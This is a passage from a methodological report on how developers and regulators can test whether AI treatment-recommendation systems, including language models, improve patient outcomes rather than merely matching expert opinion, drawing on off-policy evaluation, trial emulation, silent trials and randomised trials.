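Opinions and guidelines supplied the answers in 702 of the 789 studies (89%), and patient outcomes in 51 (6%). Of the 180 studies that focused on treatment and provided a test other developers could reuse, 16 used patient outcomes and none used outcomes from a randomised trial. A language model first sorted the studies from their titles and abstracts, and people then checked its work. A few studies may still be in the wrong category, but the difference between 702 and 51 is too large for that to matter much.

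### What agreement is good for

Very low agreement with clinicians known to be reliable is a strong warning that a system is inaccurate. If the clinicians are right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the system agrees with them only 40% of the time, it can't be right more than 45% of the time. Comparing a system with clinicians is therefore a sensible test of basic competence, especially for routine cases in which good trials support the usual treatment.

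Clinicians are also good at recognising gross errors, such as Watson's bevacizumab advice. The two oncologists who labelled lung cancer cases hardly disagreed about unsupported drugs. Such errors are rare in a random sample of answers, so developers need to test with cases chosen to provoke them.

Agreement also helps predict whether clinicians will accept a system. Doctors are unlikely to follow advice that seems wrong, and they may have legal reasons to prefer the conventional choice. Kaul and Khurshid note that in the United States, following a guideline may protect a doctor from a malpractice claim, although departing from one isn't malpractice in itself. They warn that this can favour easily defended reasoning over accurate reasoning.

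Advice that experts approve of may still change little in practice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which a language model warned clinicians about possible mistakes in their notes. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and partly followed it in 57.3%. The trial found no evidence that the system changed how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. The estimates were imprecise, so the system could have moderately improved or worsened either one.

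## Which tests on existing patient records can reveal the gap?

Before releasing a system, a developer can use data that hospitals and researchers already have to look for evidence of whether patients would do well on its advice. Comparing the system with clinicians can't show this. The first test below needs only documentation, and the last ones need thousands of patient records or trial results.

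### Trace every label to its source

The developer records who or what supplied each label, what that annotator could see, and whether a patient's outcome could have changed the label. If no outcome could have changed the labels, the model may still be good, but its training did nothing to favour treatments that work over treatments that experts merely prefer.

The labels used for testing need the same check. Kaul and Khurshid examined 1,277 questions from JAMA Clinical Challenge, a series of case puzzles in a medical journal. Of the 530 questions about what to do next, only about 232 involved choosing or changing a treatment, and the rest were about further tests. In MedHELM, a large collection of medical tests for language models, only two datasets were nominally about planning treatment. In one, the model reads the start of a clinical note and writes a plan, which is compared with a later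 part of the note, so the label is what the doctor did. In the other, the model looks for errors in notes, and only about 10% of the errors concern treatment.

Tracing labels to their source can also reveal that the training text and the test questions come from the same guidelines, in which case a model can score well by repeating the guidelines. But tracing doesn't show how often the labels are wrong, or in which direction. Even a label from real records, such as the cost of care, can look objective but be a poor proxy for health.

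### Retrain the model with other labels

For this test, the developer needs a second set of labels for the same cases, from other annotators or another hospital. The developer trains one model on each set, keeps everything else the same, and counts how many patients get a different recommendation. A high count means the advice depends on who supplied the labels.

Accuracy scores can hide this gap, as they did with the cardiac arrest models that Schoeffer and colleagues built. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 patients. For 202 of them, the model built on the assumption that the doctors were right predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less, while the model that copied the outcome of the most similar patient predicted more than 10%.

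The developer should also retrain the model on the same labels with a different random starting point, because recommendations can change even when the labels don't. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues trained a system to choose among 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses for sepsis. An algorithm first grouped the patients' measurements into 100 clusters. When the researchers repeated the clustering from other random starting points, the new recommendations agreed with the original ones only 26% of the time. A developer who had changed annotators at the same time could have wrongly attributed most of that disagreement to them.

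Retraining misses any mistake that both sets of annotators share. If two hospitals teach the same wrong rule, the two models will agree.

### Compare outcomes at the same score

If a score measures patients' risk or need, patients with the same score should do about equally well afterwards, whichever group they belong to. Researchers used this test to show that the cost-based program underestimated how ill Black patients were. The test requires the model's scores, each patient's group, and an outcome that the developer didn't use as the training label.

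Suppose 1,000 city patients and 1,000 rural patients have the same risk score. Over the next year, 100 of the city patients and 150 of the rural patients have a stroke. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Either the score misses something about the rural patients, or they received worse care after the model scored them. Measurements from around the time of the score, such as blood pressure, can help separate these explanations because later care hasn't affected them yet.

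The test works only if hospitals record the outcome equally well for both groups. If rural patients rarely get brain scans, some of their strokes will be missing from the records, and the score may look fair when it isn't. The test also can't detect an error that affects every group equally or show which treatment a patient should get.

### Use cases where opinion and outcome part ways

In most test cases, the experts' choice is a good one, so a model that copies experts and a model that has learned what works will give the same answers. To tell them apart, a developer needs cases where the experts' usual choice leads to worse outcomes than an alternative. A model that still recommends the usual choice in those cases may be copying the experts.

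Kaul and Khurshid's case of the 87-year-old woman with swollen feet is a small example. They gave the case to ChatGPT for Clinicians and ChatGPT for Healthcare as well as OpenEvidence. Neither ChatGPT product identified one of her medicines as the cause of the swelling or recommended reducing her furosemide, although both identified that she had trouble taking her medicines. However, doctors are more likely to publish cases that went well, and one patient can recover for many reasons.

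Building a larger test from patients who died after receiving the experts' choice would be a mistake. In the P and Q example, treatment A is better for group P, but a fifth of those patients die on it. If the test consisted of these deaths, a model that recommended B would appear to outperform the doctors in every case, even though more patients in group P would have died on B.

Randomised trials that contradicted common practice are a safer source, because they compare whole groups. Kaul and Khurshid point out that trials found screening for breast and prostate cancer less worthwhile than doctors had expected. Stents for stable artery disease would also be a suitable test question. But there are few such trials, and the best known are in the text that language models learn from. A model may reproduce their results and still follow expert opinion on everything else.

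### Estimate what would have happened

Off-policy evaluation uses past records of each patient's condition, treatment and outcome to estimate how patients would have fared under a different *policy*, or rule for choosing treatments. It works because doctors don't always make the same choice, so some patients will have received the treatment the model recommends for them.

A basic method is inverse-propensity weighting. The propensity, e, is the probability that a patient of a given kind received the treatment in question. If only one in five such patients received it, each of them has to represent five patients. The estimate is

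survival under the policy = (1/N) × Σ (Yᵢ / eᵢ)

where N is the number of patients in the records and Y is 1 for a survivor and 0 otherwise. The sum includes only patients who received the treatment that the policy recommends.

Suppose a hospital has these 1,000 records for groups P and Q.

| Group | Treatment | Patients | Survived | Propensity | Survivors after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
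| P | A | 630 | 504 | 0.9 | 504 / 0.9 = 560 |
| P | B | 70 | 49 | 0.1 | 49 / 0.1 = 490 |
| Q | A | 240 | 120 | 0.8 | 120 / 0.8 = 150 |
| Q | B | 60 | 39 | 0.2 | 39 / 0.2 = 195 |

For "always A", the estimated survival is (560 + 150) / 1,000 = 71.0%. For "A for P, B for Q", it is (560 + 195) / 1,000 = 75.5%.

The better rule's estimated overall advantage of 4.5 points is uncertain because only 60 patients in group Q received B. In that group, 65% survived on B and 50% on A, a difference of 15 points with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 29. The corresponding interval for the overall advantage is about 0.4 to 9 points.

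Like other ways of estimating treatment effects from records, this method works only if some patients of each kind received each treatment and the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that a developer can check the first condition in the data but not the second. Their cardiac arrest records met neither condition, because some patients had almost no chance of staying on life support and doctors had relied on unrecorded conversations with families.

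### How an advantage can be spurious

Now suppose A and B work equally well in group Q, but doctors prefer to give B to patients who look healthier. The doctors don't record this impression.

| Patients in group Q | Survived on A | Survived on B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier | 90 of 120 (75%) | 36 of 48 (75%) |
| Frailer | 30 of 120 (25%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| All | 120 of 240 (50%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |

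The bottom row is identical to the original records, so the weighted estimate is still 75.5% for the rule that gives B to group Q. In fact, 53% of group Q would survive on either treatment, and 71.9% of all patients would survive under either rule. More records would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. If the doctors had recorded who looked healthy, the developer could calculate separate propensities for healthier and frailer patients, and the estimated difference between the rules would disappear.

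Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose healthier patients are 50 percentage points more likely to survive on either treatment. The true advantage of B then depends on how much more common healthier patients are among those who received B.

| Share of healthier patients, B group minus A group | True advantage of B |
|---|---|
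| 0 points | 15 points |
| 10 points | 10 points |
| 20 points | 5 points |
| 30 points | None |
| 40 points | −5 points |

The developer can then ask clinicians which row is realistic. Their knowledge is useful here because they know why they chose each drug.

A common summary is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. Patients in group Q were 65 / 50 = 1.3 times as likely to survive on B, and

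E = 1.3 + √(1.3 × 0.3) = 1.92

A hidden factor could therefore explain the whole difference if it were 1.92 times as common among patients who received B and made survival 1.92 times as likely. If one number is smaller, the other must be larger. In the example, healthier patients were 1.6 times as common in the B group and three times as likely to survive. A much weaker factor, with an E-value of about 1.2, would make the 95% interval include no difference.

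A high E-value can be falsely reassuring. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used 44,894 records from a Korean stroke registry to train a policy for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots. The reward depended mainly on patients' disability after three months, with a penalty for early worsening. Rhee evaluated the policy with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the eventual rewards under the policy. The policy seemed better than the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), with an E-value of 18.37.

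But disability after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's results from facts recorded before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for results better than predicted. The advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29). When the outcome was disability after one year, an apparent gain of 0.0133 became a loss of 0.0004. The E-value did not reveal this problem because it concerns factors missing from the records, whereas severity was recorded and had affected the reward.

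Subtracting the predictions may also have removed some real benefit, but Rhee's cautious estimate is about 27% of it, and the advantage fell by 75%. (Rhee calculated the E-value from the gain divided by its statistical uncertainty instead of from an ordinary ratio of risks, so 18.37 isn't comparable with the 1.92 above.)

### The AI Clinician and its critics

Off-policy evaluation becomes much harder when a patient needs a series of decisions. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) every four hours. The system sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 dose combinations. It learned from past records by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 100 points for survival and −100 for death.

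The researchers then tested the system on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. They estimated that its policy was worth 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' policy. On this scale, 84.5 points would mean at most about 8% of patients died, whereas 16.4% of these patients actually died in hospital. Halving deaths from sepsis by adjusting two treatments would be extraordinary, so the estimate needed very strong evidence.

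The method used to produce it, weighted importance sampling, extends inverse-propensity weighting to series of decisions. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's creators, give the basic formula for a patient's weight:

w = product over all decisions of (probability that the new policy chooses the dose given) / (probability that doctors choose it)

If the new policy recommends exactly one dose at each decision, a patient's record counts only if the doctors gave that dose every time. Patients in Gottesman and colleagues' data had an average of 13 decisions each. If doctors matched the policy half the time, independently at each decision, only one patient in 8,192 would match at all 13, or about two of the 19,275 patients studied. Even in Rhee's stroke data, which had only two decisions per patient, the weighted records carried only as much information as an unweighted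 sample 0.21% as large.

Gottesman and colleagues tried four versions of the method on sepsis records. The two simpler versions produced values far outside the possible range of −100 to 100. One of the others gave a learned policy a higher value than the doctors' decisions, but the advantage disappeared with a version that didn't use a model of patients' outcomes. The researchers also found that learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured options that doctors had hardly ever tried.

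Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, saw a warning sign in the AI Clinician's own results, where a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models its creators had built. They argued that the weighting ignores difficult cases. When a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly affects the AI's score if the AI would have chosen different doses.

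They also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within four hours, so the summary might show normal blood pressure in a patient who received the drug. Their own version of the system recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-treatment estimate uses only patients who received neither treatment, and these were the healthiest. They said the AI's policy avoided this problem because it recommended more vasopressors on average than doctors gave. They had also restricted it to fairly common choices. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended doses. For the example of the patient with low blood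 pressure, the critics had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

The reply is convincing about that patient, who is weak evidence against the original system, and it shows that the AI Clinician didn't simply withhold treatment. But it doesn't show that the estimate is reliable. If the weighting had adjusted properly for how ill patients were, a policy of giving no treatment shouldn't have scored higher than the doctors, unless the treatments did more harm than good. The same method could have misjudged the AI's policy, which also differed from the doctors'. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is "a very difficult problem" and that the system needed prospective testing before any clinical use.

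*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes another concern from this debate, that rare treatments can have high but unreliable estimated values. Suppose ten rare treatments each have a true survival rate of 50%, and the records contain five patients for each. There is an 87% chance that at least one will show a survival rate of 80% or more, and an algorithm that looks for the best result will tend to pick that treatment.

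### Language models and off-policy evaluation

A language model usually recommends treatment in free text, which doesn't give a clear probability for each possible dose. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* solves this by making the model choose among the same kind of 25 dose combinations and reading off the probability of each. The researchers tested several policies on 500 patients, scoring survival as 1 and death as −1. They used fitted Q-evaluation, which models outcomes, and a *doubly robust* estimate, which combines such a model with a weighting correction.

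| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Language model with no sepsis training | 0.181 | 0.308 |
| Full system, with choices guided by outcomes | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| Numerical policy modelled on the AI Clinician | −0.517 | 0.646 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 |

The untrained language model, Qwen3-4B, scored below the doctors on both estimates, which is the kind of gap this test should reveal. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model scored much closer to the doctors. The policy modelled on the AI Clinician scored worse than the doctors on one estimate and better on the other, so a researcher who reported only one estimate could have reached either conclusion. The doubly robust estimate for random doses was below −1, which is impossible because no policy can score that low.

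The two estimates agree, which makes the full system's result more credible, but there are reasons to doubt it. A value of 0.881 would mean that at most about 6% of patients died, compared with 15.2% in the records. The researchers capped nearly half of the weighting ratios because they were so extreme, and they warn that the values are not estimates of changes in mortality. At a second hospital, in Beijing, the system's advantage over the doctors was 0.058, with a 95% interval that included zero.

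Language models can also supply data for the evaluation. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) used them to predict how a patient's measurements would have changed under a treatment the patient didn't receive. The researchers converted these predictions into rewards and added them to the real records. This can fill gaps where doctors rarely chose a treatment, and it is cheaper than asking experts. But the predictions are AI-written labels. If they reflect the experts' mistaken beliefs, the test will contain the same errors it was meant to detect.

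### Emulate a trial

Target trial emulation means writing the protocol for an ideal randomised trial, then following it as closely as existing records allow. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out this approach in 2016. To test a model that recommends treatments, the developer specifies in advance which patients qualify, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts, which outcome counts and how to adjust for differences between patients. It is a warning sign if patients who received the treatment the model would have recommended do no better than comparable patients who didn't.

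Starting follow-up at the right time prevents an error that weighting alone doesn't fix. Suppose 1,000 patients leave hospital, and 100 die within a month. Half of the 900 survivors then start a drug that has no effect, and 10% of each half die over the next year. Comparing everyone who ever took the drug with everyone who never did gives 45 deaths among 450 patients (10%) and 145 among 550 (26%). The drug seems to prevent most deaths because patients had to survive a month to get it. A trial would have enrolled patients at one month, and an emulation that does the same gives a death rate of 10% in both groups.

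Kaul and Khurshid recommend building new tests for medical AI as target trial emulations. Emulation needs detailed, dated records, and it can't remove the effect of hidden differences between patients. Developers can check for these differences by emulating a completed trial. If the records don't reproduce the trial's result, the developer has little reason to trust what they show about the model.

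### Predict the results of finished trials

A developer can also describe a finished randomised trial to the model and ask how much better one group did than the other. Because the trial assigned treatments by chance, doctors' preferences don't distort the result. Existing benchmarks of this kind often have the model predict whether the trial "succeeded" instead. According to Kaul and Khurshid, one called TrialBench counts a trial as negative if it enrolled too few patients, and another, CTO, infers some missing results from stock prices.

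Predicting the size of the effect is better, but a model can do this fairly well without understanding the treatment. It may have learned, for example, how many patients with a certain disease usually improve on a placebo. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, built a test from 7,207 trials that controls for this. Each model predicts the difference between two groups once with the treatment named and once with it hidden. The measure of interest is

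interventional skill = 1 − (squared error with the treatment named / squared error with it hidden)

A skill of zero means naming the treatment didn't help. The table shows results for 878 comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes. The middle columns give the share of squared error that a model removes compared with always guessing the average effect.

| Model | Treatment named | Treatment hidden | Interventional skill |
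|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on earlier trials | 21% | 30% | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 46% | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 29% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 36% | 0.08 |

The model trained on earlier trials did worse when it was given the treatment, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept most of its accuracy when it wasn't, so the four models' good results in the first column don't by themselves show that they can predict treatment effects. Sonnet does use some knowledge of the drugs. When Koyun swapped the two groups, Sonnet's prediction changed direction in 86% of cases, and naming an unrelated drug made its predictions worse than naming none. Sonnet was also overconfident: its 90% intervals contained the true result only 70% of the time.

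These skill scores are probably too low, because the rest of a trial's description reveals a lot about the hidden drug. Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed the drug's class correctly 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Naming the drug therefore added less than it would have if the description had revealed nothing about it.

The bigger danger is that the results may already have been in a model's training data. Koyun looked for trials that had finished and reported results only after Llama's training data ended, and excluded any with an earlier publication. This left 217 comparisons. Llama's skill was 0.01 on these and 0.10 on the others. Memorized results could explain the difference, but so could chance, because the 95% interval for the newer trials runs from −0.10 to 0.12. Almost no trials were recent enough to check the two Claude models. A developer should therefore reserve new trials for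 this test, block the model's access to the web, and remove any text written after the results were known. Koyun found that even the official descriptions of patient groups sometimes hinted at the outcome.

Even if a model predicts trial results well, it may not choose well for individual patients. Trials measure average effects, often in people healthier than those a doctor sees. An 87-year-old with heart failure who keeps missing her pills is unlikely to resemble the average participant in any trial. Many trials also never post their results.

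## What can only a prospective study show before release?

Researchers have to follow new patients in a prospective study to find out how doctors would react to the new system's advice and whether patients would do better as a result. Past records can't show this because they cover patients whom doctors treated without the system.

Before release, a developer can run a silent trial, then a blinded comparison on sealed cases, a supervised pilot and finally a randomised trial. Only a randomised trial that measures patient outcomes can reliably distinguish a system that helps patients from one that merely agrees with experts. The earlier stages cost less and can catch serious problems.

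### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases but clinicians can't see its output. This can reveal failures that don't appear in old data. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live cases, which is no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two more silent trials.

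A silent trial, which hides a system's forecasts from doctors, can score those forecasts against outcomes. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports one at Great Ormond Street, a London children's hospital. For six months, a model predicted how long each of 1,052 heart patients would stay, and the researchers compared its predictions with the actual stays. Hiding predictions also keeps such a test fair, because if doctors see a warning and prevent the complication, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

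Treatment advice is harder to test this way because nobody follows it, so the trial can't show how patients would have done if their doctors had. The developer could compare patients whose doctors happened to agree with the system to patients whose doctors didn't, but this comparison would be confounded in the same way as the survival comparisons for Watson.

Some silent trials don't use patient outcomes. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* says researchers may compare the AI's hidden outputs with outcomes or with some other reference standard. If that standard is the clinicians' own decision, the trial is another test of agreement with clinicians. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, silent trials vary widely and have no formal guidance, so a hospital should ask which reference standard the developer used.

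### Blinded comparisons on sealed cases

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that developers compare a changed system with the version it would replace, using sealed cases that played no part in development. The assessors should be independent of development and shouldn't know which system wrote which answer. The developer should set the acceptance limits in advance, and check separately for harms and for failures in particular groups of patients. The proposal concerns systems shaped partly by AI judges, but the reasons for it also apply to systems shaped by human annotators.

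Suppose the doctors at one hospital wrongly prefer drug A to drug B and label the training cases accordingly. If the same doctors grade the finished system, they will mark its mistakes as correct. Assessors from a hospital that prefers B would at least expose the disagreement, but only patient outcomes could show which hospital is right.

The measured effect of a change can also depend on which AI judge scores it. In one experiment that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, new instructions reduced language models' unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one judge, but by only 13.1 points when scored by a judge from another model family. The same instructions reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

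The cases have to stay sealed because a developer who tests many versions of a system on them may pick one that scored well by luck. Suppose the developer tries 20 versions on the same 200 cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will score about 85% by chance, but it would score about 80% on new cases.

Blinding matters because assessors are easily influenced. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, wrong suggestions from an AI system roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Setting limits in advance stops a developer from seeing a 4% rate of serious errors and then deciding it is acceptable.

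If the assessors are clinicians grading written answers, a sealed comparison still measures agreement, though with more independent experts.

### Doctors who read the notes and doctors who saw the patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports on 660 visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with three years of training examined each patient and drafted a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician examined and treated the same patient independently, so the feedback did not affect anyone's care. The physician later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. For 59 patients, doctors from a local university and teaching hospital also rated the plans, using only the written records.

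| Who rated the plans | Plans with an error before AI feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors, 59 patients | 63.4% | −15.8 points |
| Treating physicians, same 59 patients | 93.2% | −3.6 points (not significant) |
| Treating physicians, 450 patients | 64.2% | −0.9 points (not significant) |

The academic doctors saw a clear improvement that the treating physicians didn't. With only 59 patients, part of the difference could be chance. The researchers had also picked these patients because the treating physicians' ratings showed serious errors or large changes, so the patients weren't typical.

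It isn't clear whether the academic doctors or the treating physicians were right. Much of their disagreement seemed to be about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, but the treating physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them.

Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on either group's opinion. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary tests for malaria (down 3.8 percentage points) but more for urinary infections (up 3.7) and anaemia (up 5.1). They didn't miss significantly fewer cases of any of the three conditions. Yet they reported that the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

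### Supervised pilots

In a supervised pilot, real patients use the system while clinicians watch and can step in. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a pilot of Google's AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. AMIE took patients' histories before urgent appointments and suggested possible diagnoses. In the 98 conversations analysed, the supervisors never had to stop AMIE for safety reasons. The researchers found one hallucination (an invented statement) and clarified medical points in five cases.

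This is encouraging, but 98 conversations are too few to rule out that about 3% of cases would need a safety stop. The study also had no comparison group, took place at one hospital, and was funded by Google's parent company, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

A pilot without a comparison group can show that patients are able to use a system and that the system doesn't often cause obvious danger, but not that patients do better with it. Its safety record also depends on the supervisors' opinions, because a supervisor who agrees with the system's mistaken advice won't intervene.

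### Randomised trials of language models

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which patients or clinicians get the system. The groups are therefore similar on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, so if the trial is large enough, researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the system. If doctors ignore its advice, the result reflects that too.

The Kenyan trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* shows that experts' ratings and patient outcomes can give different results. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, to work with or without warnings from GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis.

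Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the AI group (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, one of which had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

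Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations saw a clearer benefit. The odds that they would rate a treatment plan as appropriate were 1.71 times as high in the AI group. The researchers call this strong evidence of better care. But clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, and the Nigerian study suggests that notes can improve without decisions improving.

The trial doesn't show that the experts were wrong, either. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. GPT-4o is also much older than today's leading models.

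Even the main outcome depended partly on opinion, because two family physicians, who didn't know which group each patient was in, decided whether each reported event counted as a treatment failure. Deaths and hospital admissions require less judgement, but only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted.

An earlier study in the same network of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated the records, and researchers phoned patients to ask how they were. In *Kenya’s AI Consult reduces errors in 20000 clinical encounters*, Shroff (2025) reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the AI. What patients reported didn't differ significantly between visits with and without it.

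People may also use a chatbot without a clinician. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) describes a randomised trial based on ten medical scenarios that researchers wrote with doctors. Participants who used AI made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as an internet search.

| Study | Clinicians' ratings | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|
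| Nigeria, 660 visits | Better from the records, little or no change from doctors who saw the patients | Not measured, as nobody received the AI's advice |
| Kenya, 39,849 visits | Fewer errors | No significant difference in patients' reports |
| Kenya, 9,691 patients, randomised | Better diagnoses, plans and notes | No significant difference in treatment failure |
| Boston pilot, 98 patients | No safety stops | No comparison group |
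| Oxford, randomised | Not the main measure | Not measured, as the cases were written scenarios |

### The choice of endpoint in mammography

The result of a trial also depends on its endpoint, the measurement used to compare the groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Screening found 80.5% of cancers when radiologists used AI, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read the images without it. False alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

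These percentages imply that for every 100 cancers in the group without AI, screening found about 74, and 26 appeared between screenings. If the groups were equally large, 12% fewer means about 23 such cancers in the AI group. Those 23 are the remaining 19.5% of that group's cancers, so screening with AI must have found about 95. It therefore found about 21 more cancers, while only about 3 fewer appeared between screenings.

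Some of the other 18 cancers would probably have caused trouble later, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women would have had treatment they didn't need. Finding either kind raises the detection rate, so the rate can't distinguish between them.

Cancers diagnosed between screenings are closer to what matters to patients. They have often grown enough to cause symptoms, so a real reduction would mean some women were diagnosed sooner. The most direct measure of benefit is a fall in deaths from breast cancer, but detecting one would take a larger trial and many more years. Fewer false alarms would also be a benefit, since false alarms cause worry and further tests.

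Researchers running trials of language models face a similar choice. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that they have to balance endpoints they can clearly attribute to the model against ones that matter more, such as deaths.

### How many patients does a trial need?

Suppose 10% of patients die under current care, and a developer hopes that a new system will reduce this to 9%. The usual approximate formula for the number of patients in each group is

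n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Here

n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 0.01² ≈ 13,500

so the trial needs about 27,000 patients in total. The number depends heavily on how common the outcome is, even when the system prevents the same proportion of events.

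| Outcome rate without and with the system | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | 3,100 |
| 10% and 9% | 27,000 |
| 1% and 0.9% | 295,000 |

The Kenyan researchers estimated that detecting a modest change in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend their trial. A trial can be smaller if it measures a more frequent outcome, such as needing further treatment, but that outcome may matter less to patients or depend more on doctors' decisions.

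Another option is a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole hospitals or clinicians to use the system, because doctors can't easily use its advice for one patient and forget it for the next. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. Researchers therefore multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. The Kenyan trial planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5. With the same design effect, the trial of 27,000 patients would need about 40,500. Cluster trials are easier to run, though, because the system can become part of ordinary work. The Kenyan trial enrolled its 9,691 patients in less than three months.

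A hospital group that intends to introduce a system everywhere can also release it in stages, choosing at random which hospitals get it first. Analysts can then compare the hospitals that have the system with those still waiting, but they have to account for changes over time, such as a bad flu season. The group has to be willing to stop if patients do worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what result would reverse a release.

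### What the FDA asks for and what it leaves open

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance for developers who want advance approval of later changes to an AI device. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, it calls for a justified reference standard and for test data kept separate from development, but it doesn't specify how accurate an AI judge must be. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) adds that the test data should come from several sites. These recommendations make a test more independent but don't by themselves require patient outcomes.

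In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither final nor draft guidance. The FDA accepted comments until 19 October.

The paper suggests starting with something like a doctor's board exam, followed by "clinical confirmation". Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists five ways to do the confirmation: tests on past patients' data, silent trials, actors playing patients, clinicians' reviews of real cases, and prospective studies. Not every device would need a prospective study. Graders, including language models, should be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model.

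*FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that the FDA suggests using a panel of clinicians or a median clinician as the reference standard for many devices. If the panel's consensus counts as the correct answer, this is another test of agreement, and a device that copies the panel's mistakes will pass. A comparison with a median clinician could show that a device is better than the clinician, but only if the test scores both against something else, such as patient outcomes.

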